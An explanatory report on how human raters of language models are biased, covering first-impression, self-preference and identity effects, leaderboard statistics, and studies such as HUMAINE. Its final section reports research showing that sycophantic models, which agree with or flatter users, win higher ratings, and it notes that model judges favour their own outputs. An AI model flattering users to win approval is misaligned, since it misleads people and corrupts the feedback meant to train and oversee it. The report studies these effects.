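# Biases in human evaluation of language models: first-impression, self-preference and identity effects

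## How people rate language models and where bias enters

In human evaluation of a language model, people read what the model has written and judge how good it is. Language models are the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they answer a request, called a prompt, in text. A computer can check some of those answers, for example by running a program or verifying a sum. There is no automatic check for a letter of condolence or a plain-English account of a tenancy agreement, so developers and researchers rely on raters. A rater may be a paid worker, an expert in the subject or an ordinary user who clicks on the answer they like better.

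Developers use these judgements to compare a new model with an old one or a competitor's, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. On the website Arena, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site then reveals the names (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*). Only votes cast before the names appear count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard, according to Arena's policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

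Developers also use ratings to train the models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer people will choose, and developers adjust the language model until its answers get high predicted scores. If raters choose good-looking answers over correct ones, the reward model learns to favor them too. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that developers also use human labels to train model judges, which are language models that rate answers in place of people. A bias in a few hundred raters can therefore end up in an automatic judge that scores millions of answers.

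### Two formats

In an absolute rating, the rater scores a single answer on a scale. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), for example, raters answered Yes, Somewhat or No when asked whether a health chatbot's response was clear, helpful, accurate and complete. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, as visitors to Arena do. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

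Scores and pairwise choices can disagree about the same answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 and, separately, pairwise choices. They converted the scores into choices (a 5 beats a 4) and checked whether the two formats matched in 500 human comparisons. They differed in 58%. The disagreement is a little less serious than it looks, because the 58% includes cases where one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and the mismatches were concentrated among answers that raters saw as close in quality. But some of the disagreement followed a pattern in which people gave the denser answer a higher score, then preferred the more accurate one when they saw both together.

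### Noise and bias

Some disagreement between ratings is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of the 75 comparisons.

This kind of noise shrinks as ratings accumulate. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the standard result that if a share *p* of all possible raters would prefer answer B, and *m* randomly chosen raters vote, the observed share has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. If the population splits evenly on a pair, the observed share is typically off from the true share by about 5 percentage points with 100 votes and about half a point with 10,000.

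Bias is an error that leans the same way each time, and extra votes from the same kind of rater do not remove it. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works out how little a bigger panel helps. If *k* raters hold biases that correlate at ρ with one another, the variance of their average bias is the variance of one rater's bias multiplied by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*

The second part vanishes as *k* grows and the first part stays. In Arbuzov's example, twelve raters with similar training have biases that correlate at 0.9. Averaging cuts their noise to 0.29 of one rater's, but it cuts their bias only as well as averaging 1.1 independent raters would. This is worrying because the panel's average looks precise while keeping most of the raters' bias. These figures are calculated from a model, not measured on real panels.

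Real rating data suggest that unreliable raters can shift results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset of judgements about harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random clicking could account for part of the change, because it pulls averages toward the middle of the scale. Recruiting more people who click at random would not remove that pull, so in practice it acts as a bias.

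### What sways a rater

Psychologists have studied these errors for decades, but people who evaluate language models were slow to draw on this research. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early call to treat the psychology of raters as part of evaluation design. The framework has six pillars: consistency, scoring criteria, test sets that can differentiate between models, user experience (which includes cognitive biases), responsible practice and scalability. Elangovan and colleagues searched twenty years of papers on human evaluation in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, and found that fewer than 7% mentioned user experience in the title or abstract. This keyword search is a rough measure, because a paper can handle bias well without using those words.

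One of the main concerns about human ratings is that people mistake fluent writing for true writing. The evidence cited for this comes mostly from general psychology rather than experiments with language models, but later data fit the concern. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a site where users compare complete data analyses by two models. In 37 comparisons, three model judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Users picked the more correct report in only 40.5% of those cases. This result is only suggestive, because the sample is small and model judges decided what counted as correct.

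Such polish is one source of **first-impression bias**, the influence of whatever the rater saw first. Other sources are a description of the model, the first answer on the screen and an earlier score. Elangovan and colleagues warn that if the same model's answer always appears first, that initial impression can affect the rest of the evaluation.

In this report, **self-preference** is the tendency of human raters to favour an answer because it is their own, because it came from their own prompts or organisation, or because it repeats their own view. For example, an engineer might score her company's model above a rival that answered just as well. Recent papers usually apply the term to models instead. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) uses "self-preference bias" to mean a model's tendency to score its own outputs higher, and *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response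 Clinical Questions* (2026) measures that tendency in model judges.

A **source-identity effect** is a change in a rating caused by the rater's belief about who or what produced the answer. For example, a doctor might give a discharge letter a lower rating after reading that a machine wrote it, even though a colleague did. A statement about who or what produced an answer, whether true or false, is called a source label. A **rater-identity effect** is a systematic difference between groups of raters, as when older raters prefer one model and younger raters prefer another. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) builds such differences into its ranking, with separate adjustments for a rater's age, ethnic and political group. A rater-identity effect isn't necessarily an error, because older and younger people may want different things from an answer. In that case, the error is to report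 one group's preferences as everyone's.

### An equation for one vote

One equation can describe most of how people rate language models and where bias enters. It comes from a model of comparative judgement that Thurstone proposed in 1927. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, applied a later form of it to school exams. Twenty-three teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays in pairs, and the model used their choices to rank the essays. Language model leaderboards use the same form, called the Bradley-Terry model.

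The equation works in log-odds. The odds that A beats B are the chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number: zero for an even contest, positive if A is the favourite, negative if B is. For one vote by one rater,

log-odds(A beats B) = [*q*(A) − *q*(B)] + *d* + [*l*(A) − *l*(B)] + [*s*(A) − *s*(B)] + [*g*(A) − *g*(B)]

Here *q* is the quality raters would see in each answer if nothing else swayed them. The order term *d* is the advantage of coming first, positive if A comes first and negative if B does. The label term *l* is how much an answer gains or loses from what the rater has heard about its source. The stake term *s* is the extra favour a rater gives an answer in which they have a personal interest. The group term *g* is how much more or less the rater's group likes an answer than raters in general do. The equation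 has no separate noise term because it gives a probability, which already allows two raters in identical positions to vote differently.

Researchers already fit versions of this equation with some of these terms. Sun and colleagues include position, the strength of each model, and features such as the number of figures and tables. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French voting site, adds terms for presentation. *RSI Arena* (2026) adds the length of an answer and its headers, list items and bold text, which is one way to represent surface polish. Summing the terms is a simplification, since a label might well matter more to a rater who also has a stake. Estimating the terms requires a design that varies each of them independently of quality.

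Leaderboards usually convert log-odds to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. On that scale, a 100-point lead means the stronger model should win 64% of votes, a log-odds of about 0.58.

### Which biases change a ranking

Every term except *d* is a difference between the two answers, so a bias that raises both equally cancels out. Suppose that A is better than B by 0.2 and that no other term applies. A then wins 55% of votes. If raters are told that both answers come from an advanced new model, and this raises their view of each answer by 0.5, A still wins 55%. If they are told this about B alone, the sum becomes 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, A's share drops to 43%, and the worse answer leads. With a thousand votes, B would be ahead by more than four standard errors, so the wrong order would look settled.

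Arbuzov likewise points out that when the same judges score every model on a leaderboard, a bias can change the winner only if it raises some models' scores more than others. Similarly, the order term *d* favours no model if each comes first equally often, but it becomes a bonus for a model that always comes first.

A bias that favors one model matters more when the contest is close. A shift of 0.5 in log-odds turns an even match into 62 to 38, but it lifts a model that already wins 95% of its votes only to 97%. On DSArena, the top two models are 133 points apart, or about 0.77 in log-odds. A label that shifted the log-odds by 0.5 toward the runner-up would remove most of that lead.

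If raters overrate or underrate every model by the same amount, their pairwise votes do not change, so the error does not affect the ranking but cannot be detected from the votes. The method in *What Wins a Vote?* can determine only the differences between models' strengths, so the analysis sets the strengths to sum to zero. A leaderboard based on such votes can therefore rank models correctly without showing whether any of them is good enough to use.

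Absolute ratings score each answer on its own, so there is no second answer to cancel the bias. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe a standard model for such ratings, the many-facet Rasch model. The log-odds that an answer receives a given score rather than the one just below it equal the answer's quality, minus the criterion's difficulty, minus the rater's severity, minus a threshold for that step of the scale, so a rater's severity affects the score. If a company releases any model that averages above 4 out of 5, and a flattering description adds half a point to every score, some models that should have failed will pass.

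Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found that the arrival of a stricter reviewer hid an AI agent's improvement in a company's raw scores. The agent conducted job interviews, and reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored every batch. A second joined on 21 May and took roughly half of each batch from then on. Where both scored the same batches, the second reviewer's marks were 0.79 standard deviations lower, which pulled the overall average down by about 0.4 standard deviations. The raw trend went flat, although the adjusted scores showed that the agent had improved by 0.53.

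Harsher raters distort comparisons less when every rater scores everything. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of teams' written proposals rather than language models, the harshest of four raters gave an average score of 3.05 and the most generous 5.36. All four scored every submission, so the gap affected all teams alike and they could still be compared. The overall level of the scores still depended on who was on the panel.

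### The order of work

An evaluation team encounters the terms of the equation roughly in the order in which it makes decisions. It first chooses the raters, which determines the groups behind *g*. It keeps those raters away from their own prompts, products and opinions so that *s* stays near zero. To address *l*, it controls what raters expect of a model, because a description in advance acts much like a label, and hides who or what wrote each answer. It then arranges the answers on the screen, which is where *d* arises. Finally, it analyzes the votes, but it can correct only for influences that it recorded or varied in the earlier steps.

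## Choosing the raters and weighting their votes

Two teams can collect votes on the same pair of models without any mistakes and still report different results, because they asked different people. In an invented example, model A wins 60% of votes from younger raters and 45% from older ones. If 80% of the raters are young, A's win rate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 45 = 57%. If only 40% of the people who will use the model are young, A's win rate among them would be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51%. With a thousand votes, the margin of error on the 57% figure is about three points either way, so the team would announce a clear win for A when the two models are nearly level among users. If fewer than a third of the users were young, B would be ahead.

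More votes from the same pool would only bring the estimate closer to 57%, so the team has to decide early whose judgement the win rate should represent. Students are probably the right group for a homework helper, but the choice is much less obvious for a public leaderboard, where whoever happened to vote is a poor default. How much the choice matters depends on how much real groups of raters differ.

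### The HUMAINE study

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* reports on HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. Three researchers at Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants, ran the study. They set recruitment targets for 22 groups, or strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. One person could count toward several strata, and each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

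Participants picked their own topic and talked to two unnamed models side by side for at least three turns. Every message went to both models, so neither had easier messages to answer. Participants then answered five questions, choosing the better model or a tie on the task and its reasoning, on communication style, on keeping the conversation flowing, on trust, ethics and safety, and overall.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Further down, the order depended more on who was voting. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for instance, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the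 older one.

Older participants also declared more ties for overall winner, 12.5% against 9.7% for the youngest group. The question mattered far more than age. Participants called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety but only 10% of the time on the overall winner, probably because many of the conversations contained nothing they could use to judge safety.

These rankings come from a hierarchical model, a statistical model that estimates group differences and the overall ranking together. Each language model gets a baseline strength, plus a small bonus or penalty for each of the voter's age, ethnic and political groups. Together these adjustments serve as the group term *g* in the equation for one vote. A 21-year-old Democrat's vote might reflect age or politics, but other voters of the same age have different politics, so with enough votes the hierarchical model can distinguish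 patterns linked to age from those linked to politics.

Small groups can still show large differences by chance, so the model uses partial pooling. For each characteristic, it learns a single setting, which Prolific's *HUMAINE* compares to a volume control. For age, the setting goes up if the groups differ consistently, so the adjustments keep their size, and goes down if the differences look erratic, which shrinks the adjustments toward zero.

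The last step is census weighting, or post-stratification. The researchers average each model's group adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the national population instead of its share of the sample. A group that makes up 15% of the participants but 5% of the population counts for 5% of the average.

The model assumes that group effects add up, so that being over 55 has the same effect on a Conservative as on a Green. When the researchers tested this assumption on tie rates, particular combinations of groups accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation, depending on the country and the pair of characteristics. Some of the higher figures may be noise, since one combination (Black supporters of Reform UK) had only 26 observations.

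### What the age gap means

HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics, so the age gap is hard to interpret. If younger people ask about code and older people ask about travel, a model that is good at code will rank higher among younger people, even if both groups would judge every answer the same way.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated 21 models, had this problem. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones did, and models' ranks changed with the subject. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial matters and poorly in open-ended ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Prolific has postponed a detailed analysis of how topics and groups interact, so an unknown part of the 2.8 places may be due to differences in prompts.

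A cleaner design has everyone judge the same answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this with 15,000 people in five countries in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. For each prompt, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had picked to express different values. For example, one answer might console a grieving person in religious terms and another in secular ones. Choices varied widely within every country, so people differ in taste even when the topic is fixed. This variation among individuals doesn't show that the old differ from the young.

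The same study found that an evaluation might miss such differences because the answers shown to raters may not include the values they prefer. When the researchers drew four answers from an ordinary model, in 60% to 80% of cases none expressed traditional values, or none expressed what the study calls survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security).

Chance also affects model rankings. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the top ten models were nearly tied. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) tested models on marketing ideas. Among men, the strongest and weakest models were about 0.47 apart on the strength scale. In a non-binary group of only 128, estimates ranged from about −0.85 to 0.85, a gap of about 1.7, which the paper attributes to sampling noise.

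HUMAINE's strata are much larger than that and similar in size across age, ethnicity and politics, so noise should inflate all three averages by roughly the same amount. Even if the entire ethnicity average of 1.3 places were noise, more than half of the age average would remain. But many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a move of several places among them may mean very little.

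Prolific also has a commercial interest, because it sells access to the kind of sample that the study recommends. It has published the votes, so others can check the analysis, and its own later results give the idea less support. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a report on data through June 2026, says that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. That figure comes from measurements of people's style of judging and how much they wrote in comments. The report also applies it to which model they vote for, which those measurements don't cover, although it does add that knowing a rater's profile barely helped to predict the vote.

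Yet the same report finds that DeepSeek's models rank three to four places higher in the US, and Claude Opus models three to four places higher in the UK. Both findings can be true. In the invented example, with a population that is 40% young, age explains only about 2% of the variance in individual votes, but changing the age mix still moves A's win rate by six points. In the middle of a leaderboard, where neighbouring models each win about half their matchups against each other, a much smaller shift is enough to reorder them.

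### Bias or legitimate taste

Researchers debated how to choose raters and weight their votes well before chatbots, when they paid people to label online comments as toxic or offensive. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which annotators' characteristics affected their labels, and studies in which taking the majority label hid the views of minorities. According to *Beyond Demographics* (2025), the effects of annotators' characteristics seem strongest when the content concerns the annotator's own group, as when LGBTQ annotators judge homophobic comments.

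Attempts to predict raters' labels from their demographics have had mixed results. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which using one attribute at a time did not improve predictions, but reports that combinations of attributes do help. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes another model that did not benefit from demographic information.

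Some studies that find no effect of raters' backgrounds are too small to rule one out. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found that location, language and experience did not significantly affect whether people preferred answers revised to reduce risk. But it had only 57 participants, and one language group was 40% more likely to favour the revised answers.

Group differences don't transfer reliably between tasks. Brown and colleagues compared labels from three language models with those of human annotators. The models' labels matched those of white annotators more often on offensiveness and politeness, but matched those of non-white annotators more often on one set of toxicity labels. A team that applies a demographic correction based on someone else's data could easily shift its results in the wrong direction.

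Is a group difference an error to remove or a taste to respect? *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) sides with a line of research that treats disagreement as information about how people interpret a question, and it extends the argument to experts. That seems right for some questions and wrong for others. If raters must say which answer gives the correct dose of a drug, those who pick the wrong one are mistaken, and weighting them by the census would only reproduce the population's mistakes. If they must say which of two letters of condolence is kinder, there is no answer key, and older people's preferences are part of what the evaluation is trying to measure. (A separate problem is sycophancy, in which a model wins votes by agreeing with its raters or flattering them.)

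Asking raters "Which answer is better?" mixes the two kinds of question. In HUMAINE, ties on task performance rose from 32% among the youngest participants to 39% among the oldest, while ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20% at every age. Older participants may have noticed fewer errors, or the models may have performed equally well for them. We can't tell which from the votes without an answer key.

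A team can better identify the cause of a gap between rater groups by including some prompts with known answers. If the gap appears only when one of the responses is wrong, some raters are probably missing errors. If it is just as large when both responses are correct, it more likely reflects a difference in taste.

### Recruiting, reweighting and separate rankings

Stratified recruitment is the most direct remedy, because it guarantees enough raters in each group that matters. It is also expensive. Prolific aimed for about 1,000 people in each of its 22 strata. Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens without it by letting small samples of Americans choose a favourite model, then checking how well the choice suited everyone else. Smaller samples picked worse models more often, and all-male samples chose worse models for the whole population than mixed samples of the same size did.

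Samples of 100 white participants appeared to make better choices for the US population on average than representative samples of 100 did, but those choices left non-white participants worse off.

Reweighting is cheaper because it uses votes the team already has. Each vote's weight is the rater's group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the sample. In the invented example, a young rater's vote gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and an older rater's gets 0.6/0.2 = 3, which brings A's win rate to the correct 51%.

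Weighting the votes makes the estimate less precise. The 200 older people among the thousand raters now account for 60% of the result, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 500 unweighted votes. Its margin of error is more than four points either way, so the team can't tell which model is ahead.

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) describes a procedure for weighting raters' labels. A team identifies characteristics that affect both people's willingness to rate and the ratings they give, records them for its raters, calculates weights from a census or a good survey, and uses the weights in training. In the paper's tests, a simple version that duplicates labels from under-represented groups improved the calibration of a model that detects offensive tweets, meaning its predicted probabilities came closer to the real frequencies. The benefit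 for hate speech was harder to assess because few tweets contained it.

Weighting can't make up for a group that is missing from the sample. It also depends on older participants resembling the older people who don't take part, which is doubtful when participants are people who do paid tasks online. HUMAINE weights by age, ethnicity and politics, so a skew in education or income could remain.

Ranking models separately for each group avoids having to choose weights. This suits a company that can offer different models to different customers, or wants to know which groups its favourite model serves badly. But each ranking is based on fewer votes, and with 22 rankings a developer can usually find one in which its model does well.

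Even raters from the right population may disagree about which model is best. In Kirk and colleagues' US sample, participants chose among at most four models at a time, and the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time.

### Voting rules without a single ranking

Some preferences don't fit into one order. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, give an example with three models and two groups of raters. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3 and model 1 to model 3, each by 80 to 20. Spanish speakers agree about the first two pairs but prefer model 3 to model 1, also by 80 to 20. The Spanish speakers' preferences therefore form a loop in which every model loses to another. Fitted to their votes, the Bradley-Terry model behind most leaderboards would give all three models equal strength and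 predict an even split for every pair, although each pair actually splits 80 to 20.

A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a rank. The probabilities are set so that a model drawn at random wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any single rival. A model that beats all the others gets a probability of 1. In the Spanish speakers' loop, each model gets a third. The method also works when a developer enters several near-identical models. Exact copies share their original's probability, whereas in a Bradley-Terry ranking they can change the order of other models.

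The mix of raters still matters, sometimes a great deal. With the margins from this example, a pool that is 51% English-speaking gives model 1 all of the lottery's probability. At 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1 head to head and the two get almost half each, even though English speakers like model 3 least.

Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which choose the probabilities that give the best worst-case result over a range of plausible mixes. They tested this on Arena votes from April to July 2025, grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all the probability, while the robust one divided it among four models. On votes held back for testing, the robust lottery raised the win rate in the worst-served language group and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The result was similar for HUMAINE's votes, grouped by ethnicity.

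Some of the language differences are based on very few votes. In one of the sharpest reversals, English speakers preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash and the other groups disagreed, but there were only 5 comparisons in Chinese, 10 in Russian and 17 in Polish. A lottery is also awkward for a buyer who must install one model. It is probably more useful as a shortlist of models to offer side by side.

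### When expert raters are needed

None of these methods helps if the raters can't recognize what matters in an answer, and that could be true even of a perfectly representative crowd. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit. Some replies endorsed the poster's account of what had happened and who was to blame, which can feel supportive while making a conflict worse. A majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters both identified. The model endorsed the poster's account more often when told to act as a friend and less often when told to act as a therapist, but lay raters found the two versions about equally helpful.

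Omissions are especially hard for lay raters to notice. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), researchers with expertise in the field checked 268 answers to questions such as how to remove spyware installed by a partner, and judged 86% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. The answers came from older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the percentage is weak evidence about current ones. The most common safety failures were missing warnings that the abuser might notice the victim collecting evidence, or that changing settings could lead the abuser to escalate. A lay rater who has never dealt with such a case would have little reason to look for these warnings.

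Raters' expertise has to match the question quite closely. In a small experiment in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases where they had disagreed with a model judge. Those judging questions near but outside their specialty switched to the model's verdict more often than those who knew the specific question well. They may have been right to switch, but doing so made their ratings less independent of the model.

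Experts aren't the best judges of everything, even within their own subject. The researchers who studied technology-facilitated abuse rated the advice for accuracy, completeness and safety themselves. They used a survey to assess whether a person could act on it, because they thought only survivors of such abuse could judge that.

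## Keeping raters from judging their own work and views

The person who asked for an answer often knows best what it should do, but also has a stake in how it is rated. A rater may have written one of the competing texts or prompted the model that produced it, and may hold the opinion it defends or work for the company that built the model. Any of these can contribute to the stake term *s* in the equation for one vote. The evidence is very uneven. Experiments on agreeable answers have involved thousands of people, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how staff rate their own employer's model.

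Model judges, like human raters, can favor their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), they ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than other judges did.

### Texts the rater wrote

Experts end up judging their own work when a study compares a model with them and then asks them to be the raters. Psychology research suggests they may overrate that work. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) cites earlier findings that authors overestimate the value of their creative work, and that people value things they made themselves as highly as an expert's version and expect others to agree.

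The largest test of whether people favor their own writing over a language model's is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. A model then wrote its own version, which the writer could edit, based on the writer's agreement score, notes or full paragraph. Writers preferred the AI version in 63.0% of 4,503 cases and their own in 15.7%.

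The writers may still have favoured their own text somewhat. Separate readers, who did not know which text was which, rated the AI versions 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative on a 100-point scale, so a writer could favour her own paragraph a little and still choose the AI version. The AI version was also partly hers, since the model worked from her input. To measure the bias, a team would have to ask outsiders the same question about the same pairs. If outsiders chose the AI version 75% of the time and writers 63%, the difference would be a rough estimate of the bias.

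In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from creative writing programmes, imitated well-known authors in short excerpts, then judged pairs that set a colleague's excerpt against a model's. They preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the model had only a detailed prompt with sample passages. When the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI text in 62% of cases. Any loyalty to colleagues was too weak to prevent this reversal, but the writers didn't know which texts were human, so they had little opportunity to favour colleagues.

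In *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025), evaluators who knew the sources scored a chemistry model slightly above human experts on creativity and reasoning. The lead disappeared when the researchers hid the sources. Professional loyalty would instead predict that knowing the sources favors the human experts. Neither study shows how a specialist scores her own answer beside a model's.

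Chakrabarty and Dhillon did not let writers judge their own work. Three other writers judged each pair by majority vote, and five lay judges gave a separate verdict. With 28 judges, this rule still leaves 27 for any excerpt. If a panel's three experts wrote all the reference answers, it leaves only two for each answer, and they can tie, so the team needs a fourth. It would also be sensible to keep judges away from tasks they completed themselves, since someone who has solved a problem one way may mark down other solutions. The team should enforce the rule from its records, because people who have written with AI can misremember which parts were theirs.

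When a rater does end up judging their own material, a team can disclose it and check whether it affected the results. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of models' emotional intelligence, three annotators tried to predict how users had rated their own conversations. One annotator had been the user in one of the seven pilot conversations. Weeks later, the annotator matched their own earlier yes-or-no judgements 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.4% for other people's conversations, and did slightly worse than usual on pairwise choices. Removing the conversation changed the annotator's scores by less than 0.02. This is reassuring about that benchmark, but one person and one conversation are weak evidence about self-preference in general.

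### Output the rater prompted or edited

*Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* gives the clearest measurement of how people rate output they prompted, in this case images. In the study, 95 people used DALL-E 3 to make a picture for an online exhibition, then scored it from 0 to 10. Another 168 people who had made nothing and 169 who had entered pictures of their own scored the same pictures. The creators' scores were 1.99 points higher than those of the people who had made nothing and 1.74 points higher than those of the other entrants. These gaps are large, given that scores across the whole study had a standard deviation of 2.40.

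Factors besides pride helped inflate creators' scores for their own pictures. The ten highest-scoring pictures each earned $25, so creators had a financial reason to be generous to themselves. They had also chosen which picture to submit, so the entries already reflected their taste. But if money alone explained the inflated scores, entrants would probably also have marked rivals down to improve their own chances. Instead, they scored other people's pictures 0.24 points higher than non-entrants did, though the difference was not statistically significant.

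There is much less evidence for text. Participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) edited model-written text to sound more like themselves. They rated the result 0.56 standard deviations closer to their style and 0.53 standard deviations more usable than the original. Automatic measures also showed that editing had brought the text closer to their style, so at least part of the improvement was real. The ratings can't show how much higher people rated the text because they had worked on it.

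Another line of research measures psychological ownership, the feeling that a text belongs to you. Joshi and Vogel had 31 people write short stories in four ways (*Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, 2024). On a 7-point scale, average ownership was 1.80 after a three-word prompt, 3.90 after a prompt of 50 to 100 words, 4.57 after one of 150 to 200 words, and 6.29 when participants wrote the story themselves. In a follow-up with 29 participants, they made short prompts tedious to submit by requiring users to hold down a button or move a slider up and down repeatedly (*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, 2026). Participants wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership.

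Neither paper tested whether people who write long prompts overrate the answers. The closest measure in the 2024 experiment was a question about participants' own performance, and it showed no meaningful trend across the four conditions. In the exhibition, creators rated their authorship of their own pictures 0.85 points lower on a 7-point scale than fellow entrants did, yet scored those same pictures much higher than the entrants did. Feeling like the author is evidently separate from overrating the work, so a team that wants to detect inflated ratings has to measure the ratings rather than the sense of authorship.

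Having raters compare two answers to the same prompt also limits this bias. On Arena, both models answer the visitor's own prompt, so any fondness for it cancels out. The bias remains in absolute ratings, and in comparisons where the rater has spent an hour refining one model's draft and is seeing the other's for the first time.

### Answers that repeat the rater's opinion

The effect of agreeing with the rater does not cancel as easily when two models are compared, because one may agree where the other objects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured the effect of agreement in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves as someone in a personal dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or disapproved. In the third, 800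 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

Participants rated the supportive replies higher in quality each time, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a 7-point scale, with the smallest effect in the live conversations. One of the experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. This made no significant difference to rated quality, so a friendly style doesn't seem to explain the result.

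The experiments can't show whether people reward agreement or punish disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. If people reward agreement, a developer can win votes by making an ordinary model more flattering. If they only punish criticism, more flattery won't help, although making the model more candid will still lose votes.

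Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found evidence that people rate a model lower when it puts accuracy before agreement. They asked 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and one had no special instructions. On 5-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored 0.78 lower than the unmodified one on respect, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust. The agreeable versions scored no better than the unmodified one, which could be because the unmodified model was already very agreeable. On one benchmark, it sided with the user's stated view 72% of the time, against 55% for the accuracy-first version.

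In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing the models to accept wrong answers. The accuracy-first version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct and the unmodified one with 59.6%. A leaderboard based on satisfaction could therefore rank the less reliable model first. But the participants were discussing opinions rather than facts, so they couldn't reward accuracy. Naveed and Fain also can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of the model's tone when it disagreed.

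*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the user's view and 4.56 for one that opposed it. The opposing chatbot's lower score was partly due to poor argument, since one participant complained that it gave up its position after a single question.

There is also evidence that people reward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A team could therefore ask raters separately whether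 the AI was useful and whether they enjoyed the conversation. However, some participants in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found an overly agreeable assistant disingenuous and trusted it less.

There is good evidence that people mark down answers that tell them they are wrong. It is less clear how much a model's ratings would improve if it agreed with people more than current models already do.

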